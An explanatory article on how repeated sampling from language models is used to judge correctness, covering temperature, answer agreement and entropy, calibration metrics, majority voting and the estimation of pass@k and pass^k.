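# Agreement among repeated model outputs as a sign of correctness, and how to read pass@k

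## What is measured when a model answers the same question many times

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The choice of each token is partly random, so the same question asked twice may get two different answers. Researchers use this variation by asking a model the same question ten, forty or a hundred times. Some measure how closely the answers agree, and take close agreement as a sign that the model is right. Others check each answer against a key or a test and report how often the model succeeded, under names such as pass@1 and pass@k.

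Researchers call each output a sample. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) compares outputs from PaLM-540B, a Google language model, on a short arithmetic problem. Henry cycles 60 miles and stops twice, once after 20 miles and once 15 miles before the finish. The task is to find the distance between the stops, which is 25 miles. When the software always took the most probable next token, the model subtracted the first 20 miles but not the last 15, and answered 40. Two outputs generated with random sampling reached 25.

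### Why the answers vary

At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the software draws a token at random according to those probabilities. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives the standard formula, where z is a token's logit and T is a setting called the temperature:

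P(token) = exp(z / T) ÷ the sum of exp(z / T) over all tokens

Temperature 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature increases the differences between tokens, and a higher one reduces them. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that as temperature approaches zero, the top token takes all the probability, which amounts to greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token), and that at very high temperatures every token becomes equally likely. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1 would have probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2.

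A model that writes a hundred tokens of working makes a hundred random draws, one for each token. One early draw can send the working down a different path, though two different paths can still end in the same number. The answer distribution is the probability that the model gives each distinct answer to the question. Computing it exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible path, so people estimate it by sampling many answers. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, may not produce the most probable answer. For Henry's ride, it can return 40 while sampling mostly returns 25.

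Temperature affects final answers as well as individual tokens. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) had models choose travel destinations for two kinds of traveller from three airports, and the choices became more spread out as temperature rose in all six combinations. Agreement therefore depends on the settings as well as the model, so a comparison between one model at temperature 0.2 and another at 1.0 is hard to interpret.

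Setting the temperature to zero usually does not remove all chance from a model's output, although in theory it should. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes asking the open-weight model Qwen3-235B for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct texts. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then split at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

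The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size changes the order of the additions. A tiny change in a logit can swap the ranking of two tokens that were almost tied. When Thinking Machines rewrote the computation so that batch size no longer mattered, all thousand texts came out the same. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the same noise also shifts token probabilities above temperature zero, though it matters less for models whose probabilities are already close to 0 or 1.

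### Ten samples without an answer key

Suppose a model gives these ten answers to the question about Henry's ride: 25, 25, 40, 25, 25, 45, 25, 40, 25, 40. (The numbers are invented.) Someone who doesn't know the right answer can still work out several things from these answers.

Agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer, here 6 out of 10, or 0.6. A majority vote returns that answer, 25. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2024) also uses the gap between the shares of the two most common answers, here 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, because agreement alone may not reveal a close runner-up, which is a warning sign.

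Entropy takes in the whole distribution. For each distinct answer, multiply its share by the base-2 logarithm of that share, add up the results and reverse the sign:

−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.30 bits

Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 bits, and ten different answers have an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. Low spread therefore means high agreement and low entropy.

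Both measures depend on the number of samples. With ten samples, agreement can change only in steps of 0.1. The maximum possible entropy also rises with the number of samples. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) sampled a small model five times on a multiple-choice question and got D, A, B, D and C, which gives an entropy of 1.92 bits. This is close to complete scatter, since the maximum for five samples is 2.32 bits. The same 1.92 bits from ten samples would be much less alarming because the maximum would be higher.

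### Which answers count as the same

Sentences are harder to compare than numbers because different strings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", can have the same meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those that a language model judged to entail each other, given the question. Semantic entropy is the entropy over these groups instead of over the exact wordings. In its simplest version, the probability of a group is the share of samples that fall into it, so the calculation is the same as the one above, with meanings in place of numbers.

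Measured agreement depends heavily on how answers are grouped. In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) ran five models ten times per question at temperature 0.2. Average agreement in wording was 0.11 to 0.26, where 0.10 would mean that every run was different. Similarity in meaning for the same runs was 0.94 to 0.97. Most of the variation was paraphrase, although Buskila warns that similarity scores of this type have a high baseline, so 0.94 indicates less agreement than it appears to.

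Grouping can separate answers that mean the same thing or merge answers that differ. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, answers that dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and to 1 October 1998 ended up in separate groups, so the model looked uncertain when it was not. In another, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. A loose measure of similarity could easily merge those two. The simplest rule is to match strings, as OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) did when it asked models each short factual question a hundred times. String matching works tolerably for names and dates but badly for anything longer.

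### Spread in answers and spread in correctness

The success rate, p, is the probability that a single sample is correct on a particular question. Six of Henry's ten samples match the answer key, so the estimated success rate is 0.6. This equals the agreement only because the majority answer is correct. If the correct answer were 40, which three samples gave, agreement would still be 0.6, but the estimated success rate would be 0.3.

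If each sample scores 1 when it is correct and 0 when it is wrong, the variance of the scores, the usual measure of spread, is p(1 − p). For Henry's ride it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. It falls to zero both at p = 1, where the model always succeeds, and at p = 0, where it always fails.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give three programming problems on which Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The corresponding variances are 0.09, 0.14 and 0.005, so results varied least on the problem that Codex almost never solved.

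Spread in answers is useful because, unlike spread in correctness, it can be measured without labels. But the two can differ. For example, the model might get two more questions wrong every time, giving the same wrong number in all ten samples on one and ten different wrong numbers on the other. Correctness has no spread on either question, but the answers to the second are all different.

| Ten samples | Agreement | Entropy (bits) | Success rate p | p(1 − p) |
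|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer each time | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Henry's ride | 0.6 | 1.30 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Same wrong answer each time | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten different wrong answers | 0.1 | 3.32 | 0 | 0 |

Without an answer key, low agreement can reveal errors that vary from sample to sample, but an error the model repeats looks the same as a reliably correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues built semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They state that it does not help where a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. Mudgal found that semantic entropy for a small Google model, Gemma3-1B, was near zero on all five benchmarks, although the model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 65%. A measure that varies so little cannot separate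 right answers from wrong ones, though the tests were small, with at most 50 questions per benchmark.

### Calibration and discrimination

Measuring how often a model repeats the same error takes many questions with known answers. The usual approach is to treat agreement as a confidence score, a number that is supposed to reflect the chance that an answer is right. Another such score is the model's stated confidence, the percentage it writes when someone asks how sure it is. A confidence score has two separate properties to check.

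Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hundred predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which eighty should be correct. Discrimination is how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. The table below lists six invented questions, including Henry's ride (question D), and gives three confidence scores for each majority answer.

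| Question | Majority answer | Agreement | Constant score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | right | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | wrong | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| D | right | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| E | wrong | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| F | wrong | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **ECE** (lower is better) | | 0.15 | 0 | 0.35 |
| **AUROC** (higher is better) | | 0.89 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups questions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of questions. Splitting the agreement column at 0.5 gives two bins. Questions A to D have a mean confidence of 0.825 and an accuracy of 0.75, a gap of 0.075. Questions E and F have a mean confidence of 0.3 and an accuracy of zero, a gap of 0.3. The ECE is therefore (4 × 0.075 + 2 × 0.3) / 6 = 0.15.

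AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Three right and three wrong answers make nine pairs. Agreement is higher for the right answer in every pair except D and C, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average.

The other two columns show why one measure is not enough. Half of the answers are right, so a constant score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help identify which answers are right. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this case as a reason to report both measures. The low score ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but anyone who read its 0.2 as a one-in-five chance of being right would be badly misled.

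The table is so small that a single repeated error would noticeably worsen the results. If all ten samples on question C had given the same wrong answer, its agreement would be 1.0, the AUROC would drop to 0.72 and the ECE would rise to 0.18.

Researchers disagree about which measure to prioritize. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC, partly because agreement over a handful of samples is too coarse to read as a probability. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers AUROC less useful for deployment because adding the same amount to every confidence leaves it unchanged. A good ranking is enough for sending the least certain tenth of answers to a human reviewer, but accepting every answer above 90% confidence requires the confidences to match how often the answers are correct. ECE measures that match, but its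 value depends on the bins. With ten bins instead of two, the agreement column has an ECE of 0.32 instead of 0.15. Lyu and colleagues therefore prefer the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which needs no bins.

### The summary figures and where they came from

Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single sample over a set of questions. Pass@k is the average probability that at least one of k samples is correct. Pass^k is the average probability that all k samples are correct. Majority-vote accuracy (maj@k or cons@k) is the share of questions on which the most common of k answers is right. On a question with a success rate of 0.6, three independent samples give a pass@3 of 0.94 and a pass^3 of 0.22.

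Pass@k grew out of work on generating programs, where running tests settles whether an attempt is correct. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) translated pseudocode into C++ and measured the "success rate at B", the share of problems for which the system found a working program within B trials. A budget of 100 trials raised this rate from about 25% to 44.7%. The trials came from a search through candidate programs in rough order of probability, not from repeated draws from one distribution. Chen and colleagues applied the idea to independent samples and called it pass@k. Codex solved 28.8% of their 164 programming problems with one sample each, and 70.2% when at least one of a hundred samples had to be correct. The best temperature depended on k. For one of the smaller Codex models, it was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred, because variety helps when one success is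 enough.

Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting over sampled reasoning, which they called self-consistency. They drew 40 samples per question and kept the most common final answer, which raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the output did not improve accuracy, because those probabilities were nearly the same for all of a question's outputs. They expected voting to work because they hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, however different, reach the same answer, while mistaken ones are less likely to agree. They also found that agreement on GSM8K correlated with accuracy, and suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure.

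## What probability theory says agreement can and cannot show

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that mistaken lines of reasoning rarely agree. Only experiments can establish whether this is true. Probability theory addresses the narrower question of what one can in principle learn from repeated samples.

Each sample is a draw from the model's answer distribution for one question. By the law of large numbers, the share of samples that give a particular answer approaches the probability of that answer as the number of samples grows. A thousand samples therefore describe the distribution much more exactly than ten. But the distribution depends only on the model's weights, the prompt and the sampling settings. If a model has learned a wrong date, its thousandth sample comes from the same distribution as its first, and brings no new information about the true date. (A model that searches the web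 or runs experiments while it answers is an exception, because each run can bring in fresh evidence.)

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) makes this distinction for probability estimates. Repetition can reduce the variation between measurements, but correcting any error that remains in their average requires a better method.

### Bias and variance in numerical answers

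When the answers are numbers, the total error splits into bias and variance. Bias is the difference between the average answer and the true value. Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average.

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a model forecasts a shop's sales five times and gives 41, 42, 42, 43 and 42 units, and the shop then sells 60. The average forecast is 42, so the bias is −18 and its square is 324. The variance is 0.4, which makes the mean squared error 324.4. Before it knew its actual sales, the shop could calculate only the variance, which is about 0.1% of the mean squared error.

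Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n but doesn't change the bias. In this example, even an unlimited number of forecasts would reduce the error only from 324.4 to 324. Averaging one person's guesses has the same limitation. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes an experiment with 428 participants in which averaging two guesses from one person worked as well as averaging guesses from 1.11 people. With three weeks between the guesses, the figure rose to 1.32. Any error a person repeats in every guess stays in the average, and only other people's guesses can reduce it.

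A language model can also give the same wrong answer every time. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash when the organization Kreeda Bharti was established. The correct year is 1992. The model's answers were 1986 ± 0 at temperature zero and 1991.7 ± 8.4 at the default temperature. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the mean squared error was 36 at temperature zero, all from bias, and about 71 at the default, nearly all from variance. A single answer was therefore closer on average at temperature zero, but averaging ten answers at the default would have cut the expected squared error to about 7.

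They also asked when Lake Fucino, which was declared drained in 1878, had been drained. This time the model gave 1870 ± 0 at temperature zero and 1875 ± 5 at temperature 1, for mean squared errors of 64 and 34. Even without averaging, an answer at temperature 1 had a lower expected squared error. These results show that lowering the temperature can remove spread and add bias, though two questions are too few to show how often this happens.

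Weather forecasters face a related problem when they run a forecast many times from slightly different starting points and compare the spread of the results with the forecast error. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) stresses that this comparison assumes unbiased forecasts. In one of its simulations, the forecasts were systematically too low and too widely spread, but the two faults offset each other, so the spread matched the error.

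### Where a majority vote ends up

Names and multiple-choice letters can't be averaged, so people usually combine them by majority vote. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.4, gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.5, and gives various other answers with probability 0.1. As samples accumulate, each answer's share approaches its probability, and the wrong answer eventually takes a permanent lead.

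| Samples | Chance that the vote is right | Chance that at least one sample is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 37% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 14% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

The last column is pass@k for this one question. For ten samples it is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%. In the vote column, ties are broken at random.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that as the number of samples grows, the vote converges to the model's most probable answer, right or wrong. The vote's accuracy on any one question therefore tends to either 1 or 0, provided that no two answers tie for first place. This is why variety affects vote accuracy and pass@k differently. According to *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025), a vote needs the right answer to be the most probable one, but someone who can recognize the right answer among the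 samples needs it only to have some probability.

The speed of convergence depends on the gap between the two most probable answers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound in which K is the number of samples, m the number of possible answers and γ the gap:

P(vote returns the most probable answer) ≥ 1 − (m − 1) × e^(−Kγ²/2)

With three possible answers and a gap of 0.5, 40 samples guarantee a probability of 98.7%. With a gap of 0.1, the same guarantee requires 1,000 samples. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct.

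The right answer can win a vote without a majority. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) notes that 20% of the samples can be enough if the wrong answers all differ from one another. In the worst case, the wrong answers are all the same, and the right answer needs more than half of the samples. Bay and Yearick analyzed 256 samples per problem from a small Llama model on 500 competition math problems. The vote's accuracy levelled off at 45%, although the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the vote's correct answers therefore came from problems the model usually got wrong, because its errors were scattered, as Wang and colleagues had hypothesized.

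Errors are not always so scattered. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two families of small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option graduate-level science questions, and found that voting hurt on 56.6% of the questions for one family and 65.7% for the other. A benchmark's overall score can hide such losses. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) explains that benchmark scores rise smoothly with more votes because they average over many questions, and the chance of a correct vote on each question approaches 0 or 1 at a different speed.

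Some researchers apply bias and variance to discrete answers too. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) generally drew at least 30 samples per question and calculated error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that is variance. This share grew as models reasoned for longer. However, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that whenever the most common answer is right, the measure counts all of the error as variance, however rare the errors are. Over a set of questions, the share is roughly the number of samples that differ from the most common answer divided by the number that are wrong. A high share on long problems therefore does not necessarily mean that more sampling would fix most of the errors. On the question with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, half of the samples differ from the most common answer and 60% are wrong, so variance makes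 up about 83% of the error, even though a vote over enough samples is almost certain to be wrong.

Counting final answers ignores the reasoning in each sample, which may hold useful information. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) divided 128 samples per question from a small Qwen model into 16 groups. On one philosophy question, the groups voted 10 to 6 for a wrong option. Their alternative to voting gives more weight to groups that agree internally and passes the remaining weight to groups with similar reasoning. It chose the right option on that question and raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice benchmark, from 40.7% to 42.2%. The possible gain was small, since a perfect choice among the 16 groups' answers would have scored 44.7%.

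### Condorcet's theorem and shared errors

The best-known mathematical argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a jury chooses between two verdicts by majority vote, each juror has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and the jurors' errors are independent. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the jury (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. If each juror is right with probability 0.6, a jury of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a jury of 101 about 98%. If each juror is right with probability 0.4, a jury of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

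The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) also covers a version with more than two options, in which each juror only needs to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one.

Repeated samples from one model satisfy the independence condition on a single question. Bay and Yearick compared five separate runs of the Llama model and estimated the correlation between samples on the same problem at 0.0007, after accounting for the problem's difficulty. But the model's success rate on that question may be below one half. The average success rate over a whole benchmark may be well above one half, but then independence fails, because all the samples on a question come from the same weights and so share the same systematic errors.

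For example, suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions, with a success rate of 0.8 on 70 of them and 0.2 on the other 30. As the number of samples per question grows, the accuracy of a majority vote converges to 70%, because the vote gets the 30 hard questions wrong. Someone who applied Condorcet's theorem to the average success rate of 0.62 would instead expect a large vote to be right nearly every time. The theorem doesn't apply to the whole set because errors on the same question are dependent. A randomly chosen sample is wrong 38% of the time, but if one sample on a question is wrong, another sample on that question is wrong 58% of the time.

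The correlation in this example is 0.32. Bay and Yearick measured correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 for Llama 3 models on two math benchmarks. They calculate that 10,000 samples per problem are only about as informative as two independent samples for estimating average accuracy on such a benchmark. Adding new problems improves the estimate much more for the same amount of computation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same conflict for human juries. Jurors who see the same evidence tend to err together, so their votes are independent only within a given set of circumstances. But in misleading circumstances, the average juror is more likely to be wrong than right. *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) gives the example of wind carrying an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. In this model, the truth affects the votes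 only through the shared evidence. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and adding more jurors can't raise it beyond that.

For a language model, the weights and the prompt take the place of the shared evidence. Dietrich and List assume that each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would. A language model can fail to meet this assumption even when the evidence is good. For instance, it can output a wrong date more often than the right one, even though its training data contained the right one.

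Sampling from several models may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. The typical range for pairs of human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

### How exactly a few samples measure agreement

Agreement among a few samples is an imprecise estimate even of how often the model gives an answer. If ten out of ten samples give the same answer, the model might give that answer every time. But a model that gives it only 80% of the time would still produce it ten times in a row with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

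The usual way to express this uncertainty is a one-sided 95% lower bound. For n identical samples, it is the probability q at which a run of n would happen only 5% of the time:

qⁿ = 0.05, so q = 0.05^(1/n)

| Identical samples | Lower bound on the answer's probability |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.74 |
| 50 of 50 | 0.94 |

Five identical samples are therefore compatible with a model that gives a different answer almost half of the time. Reaching a lower bound of 0.99 takes 299 identical samples. (The calculation treats the answer as fixed in advance. Choosing it after seeing the samples makes the bound slightly too optimistic, mainly when there are only a few.)

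Mixed results are even less informative. For Henry's ride, where six of ten samples gave 25, the lower bound on the probability of that answer is about 0.30. Ten samples are too few to be confident that 25 is even the model's most probable answer.

Entropy has a similar weakness, because a small sample tends to miss rare answers, which makes the spread look too low. Sakai and colleagues use a standard correction that increases with the number of distinct answers seen. It would raise the entropy for Henry's ride from 1.30 to 1.44 bits, but it adds nothing when all the samples agree.

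### Small answer spaces and temperature

What counts as high agreement depends on how many answers are possible. With four options, the most probable one must have a probability of at least 1/4. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) contrasts GPQA Diamond, a four-option benchmark, with AIME, a math competition whose answers are integers from 0 to 999, so the minimum is far lower. The paper therefore treats agreement as a score, not a calibrated probability.

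Small samples raise the agreement expected by chance even further. A program that picked one of four options at random ten times would average an agreement of 0.42, because one option usually comes up more often than the others. If it picked integers from 0 to 999, the range of AIME answers, the average would be about 0.10. An agreement of 0.4 is therefore almost no evidence that a model favors a particular answer on a four-option question, but it is strong evidence of this on AIME.

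A model's preference for certain answer letters can also raise agreement. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content under every ordering on only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for the larger GPT-4.1. Some of the agreement under a fixed ordering therefore came from the positions of the options.

Other measures fall to zero when answers are evenly split. When four answers are equally common, agreement is 0.25, but the gap between the two most common answers is zero. Lyu and colleagues' entropy-based score is also zero. It divides the entropy by its maximum for the number of distinct answers seen and subtracts the result from 1. These scores make an even split easier to recognize, but they are no better than agreement at detecting a shared misconception.

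Temperature changes agreement without changing what the model has learned. Suppose the answer is a single letter, so the softmax formula applies to it directly, and three options have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.25, the top option's probability rises to 0.71. The same option stays on top at every temperature above zero, so a vote over enough samples always gives the same answer. Two laboratories that report agreement of 0.71 at temperature 0.25 and 0.50 at temperature 1 may therefore have tested the same model.

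The effect of temperature is harder to predict for longer answers, because it acts on every token of the working and can change which final answer is most probable. The shift can be large, as in the Kreeda Bharti example, where the average answer moved by almost six years.

### When agreement would equal accuracy

Agreement would equal accuracy if the model's answer distribution were calibrated over a population of questions, meaning that answers the model gives with probability q are right a fraction q of the time. Training a model to predict text rewards calibrated probabilities, which is some reason to expect base models to come close to this condition.

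Suppose a model answers 100 questions many times each, and on every question it gives one answer in 70% of samples and another in 30%. If the model is calibrated on these questions, the more common answer is right on 70 of them and the less common one on the other 30. A majority vote over many samples then scores 70%, the same as the agreement rate. A single sample scores only 58% on average, since 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so agreement matches the accuracy of the vote and not pass@1.

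This match holds only at one temperature. If the answers are single letters, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the agreement to 0.84, while the vote's accuracy stays at 70%.

It also holds only for the population as a whole. Suppose 20 of the 100 questions are about a topic on which the training data contained a common misconception, and the vote is right on 4 of these and on 66 of the other 80. The total is still 70 out of 100, so the model is calibrated. But on that topic alone, an agreement of 0.7 goes with an accuracy of 20%.

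The model's success rate on a single question is 0.7 if the question is one of the 70 where the majority answer is right, and 0.3 if it is one of the 30 where the majority answer is wrong. More samples would measure the 70–30 split more exactly, but they can't show which case it is, because the split is the same in both.

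## How pass@1, pass@k and pass^k are computed and what each one averages

With an answer key, you can tell these two cases apart by marking each sample right or wrong. The share of correct samples estimates the success rate, p. Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k average these success rates in different ways.

If k samples are independent, the probability that all of them are wrong is (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The probability that all of them are right is p^k. Averaging over the questions gives the three figures:

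pass@1 = average of p

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = average of p^k

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"). These agents have to succeed with every customer, not just once in several tries. When k is 1, pass@1, pass@k and pass^k are equal.

Pass@k and pass^k should be calculated for each task and then averaged, because applying their formulas to the average success rate can give the wrong result. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the example of an agent with a success rate of 0.2 on three quarters of its tasks and 0.8 on the rest, so its pass@1 is 0.35. Calculating pass@5 for each kind of task and then averaging gives 75%, but putting 0.35 into the formula gives 88%. For pass^5, the correct figure is 8.2%, but using 0.35 gives 0.5%.

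Unless every question has the same success rate, the shortcut of computing both metrics from the average pass@1 makes pass@k too high and pass^k too low for any k above 1. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives the inequality for pass^k, which is that pass^k is at least the k-th power of pass@1, and recommends using it as a check. If pass^k is far above that power, the trials probably share something that makes them succeed or fail together.

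### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of samples

A model's success rate on a question has to be estimated from n samples, c of which are correct. The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to draw k samples per question and take the fraction of questions with at least one success. This estimate is right on average but noisy, because each question contributes either 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues therefore drew 200 samples per question, for values of k up to 100, and used all of them.

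Their method amounts to picking k of the n samples at random and asking how often every pick is wrong. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of the C(n, k) possible groups, C(n − c, k) contain only wrong samples, so:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose 3 of 10 samples are correct and k is 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain no correct sample. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917. (With 200 samples the counts become enormous, so Chen and colleagues' code simplifies the fraction and multiplies it out one term at a time.)

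This estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. Any five of the ten samples, chosen without looking at the results, are independent attempts, and they all fail with probability (1 − p)⁵. The estimator averages over all 252 such groups, so its expected value is 1 − (1 − p)⁵.

Plugging the observed success rate of 0.3 into the formula instead gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.832. This is equivalent to drawing five samples from the ten and putting each one back before the next draw, so the same failure can be drawn more than once.

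The bias is easy to see with two samples from a model whose success rate is 0.5. The model's true pass@2 is 0.75.

| Correct samples out of 2 | Probability | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **0.75** | **0.625** |

An unbiased estimate can still be further from the truth than the plug-in value in a particular case. If the success rate in the earlier example were exactly 0.3, the true pass@5 would be 0.832, and the plug-in value would match it. But a model with that success rate will often get two or four answers right out of ten instead of three. Over all possible outcomes, its plug-in value averages only 0.760.

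Chen and colleagues found that the plug-in formula still underestimates pass@k even when n is more than five times k. The underestimate shrinks as n grows, so a laboratory that uses this formula can make a model look better just by drawing more samples.

The unbiased formula doesn't remove the noise. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers typically set n equal to k to save money, so each problem again scores either 0 or 1. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) also warns that the estimate becomes less stable when k is close to n.

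Zero successes are especially easy to misread because the estimate is then 0 for every k and, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, so is its usual standard error. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 0.26, by the same calculation that gave a lower bound of 0.74 for ten identical samples. With a success rate of 0.26, the true pass@10 would be 95%.

### Estimating pass^k

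The matching estimator for pass^k counts the groups that contain only correct samples:

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For the question about Henry's ride, where 6 of 10 samples were correct, the estimated pass^3 is 20/120, or 0.167. Cubing the observed rate instead gives 0.6³ = 0.216. This second method overestimates pass^3 on average, because an observed rate that is too high raises the cube more than one that is too low by the same amount reduces it.

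*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces the Thinkingbox set of 507 business tasks and runs each one 20 times, gives both the plug-in and unbiased formulas for pass^k. For a task with 10 successes in 20 trials, the plug-in estimate of pass^5 is 3.1% and the unbiased estimate is 1.6%. Two papers using different formulas can therefore report quite different reliability from identical results.

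Even the unbiased version can mislead when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Its estimated pass@8 is 100%, because any eight of the ten trials must include a success. Its estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience.

A pass^8 estimate from only ten trials of a single task is of little use. If an agent's true success rate is 0.8, its pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or 16.8%, but ten trials can only produce an estimate of 0, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. Over many sets of ten trials, these estimates average 16.8%, but any one of them can be far off. Averaging over hundreds of tasks reduces this error.

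### Two models with the same pass@1

Suppose model A has a success rate of 0.5 on every question, while model B always succeeds on half of the questions and never on the other half.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@2 | 75% | 50% |
| pass@5 | 96.9% | 50% |
| pass^2 | 25% | 50% |
| pass^5 | 3.1% | 50% |

A programmer who can run tests on every attempt should prefer model A, which solves almost everything within five tries. A company that needs the same task done correctly every day should prefer model B, at least for the half of the tasks B can do. B's failures are also easier to plan around, since a task that fails once will always fail.

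Pass@k gives credit for a correct sample even if the user has no way of finding it. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of the best of k samples, as picked by an oracle that already knows the tests. Their model Codex-S, a version of Codex further trained on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of problems with one sample and 77.5% when they used the tests to pick from a hundred samples. It solved 44.5% when they instead picked the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, which requires no tests.

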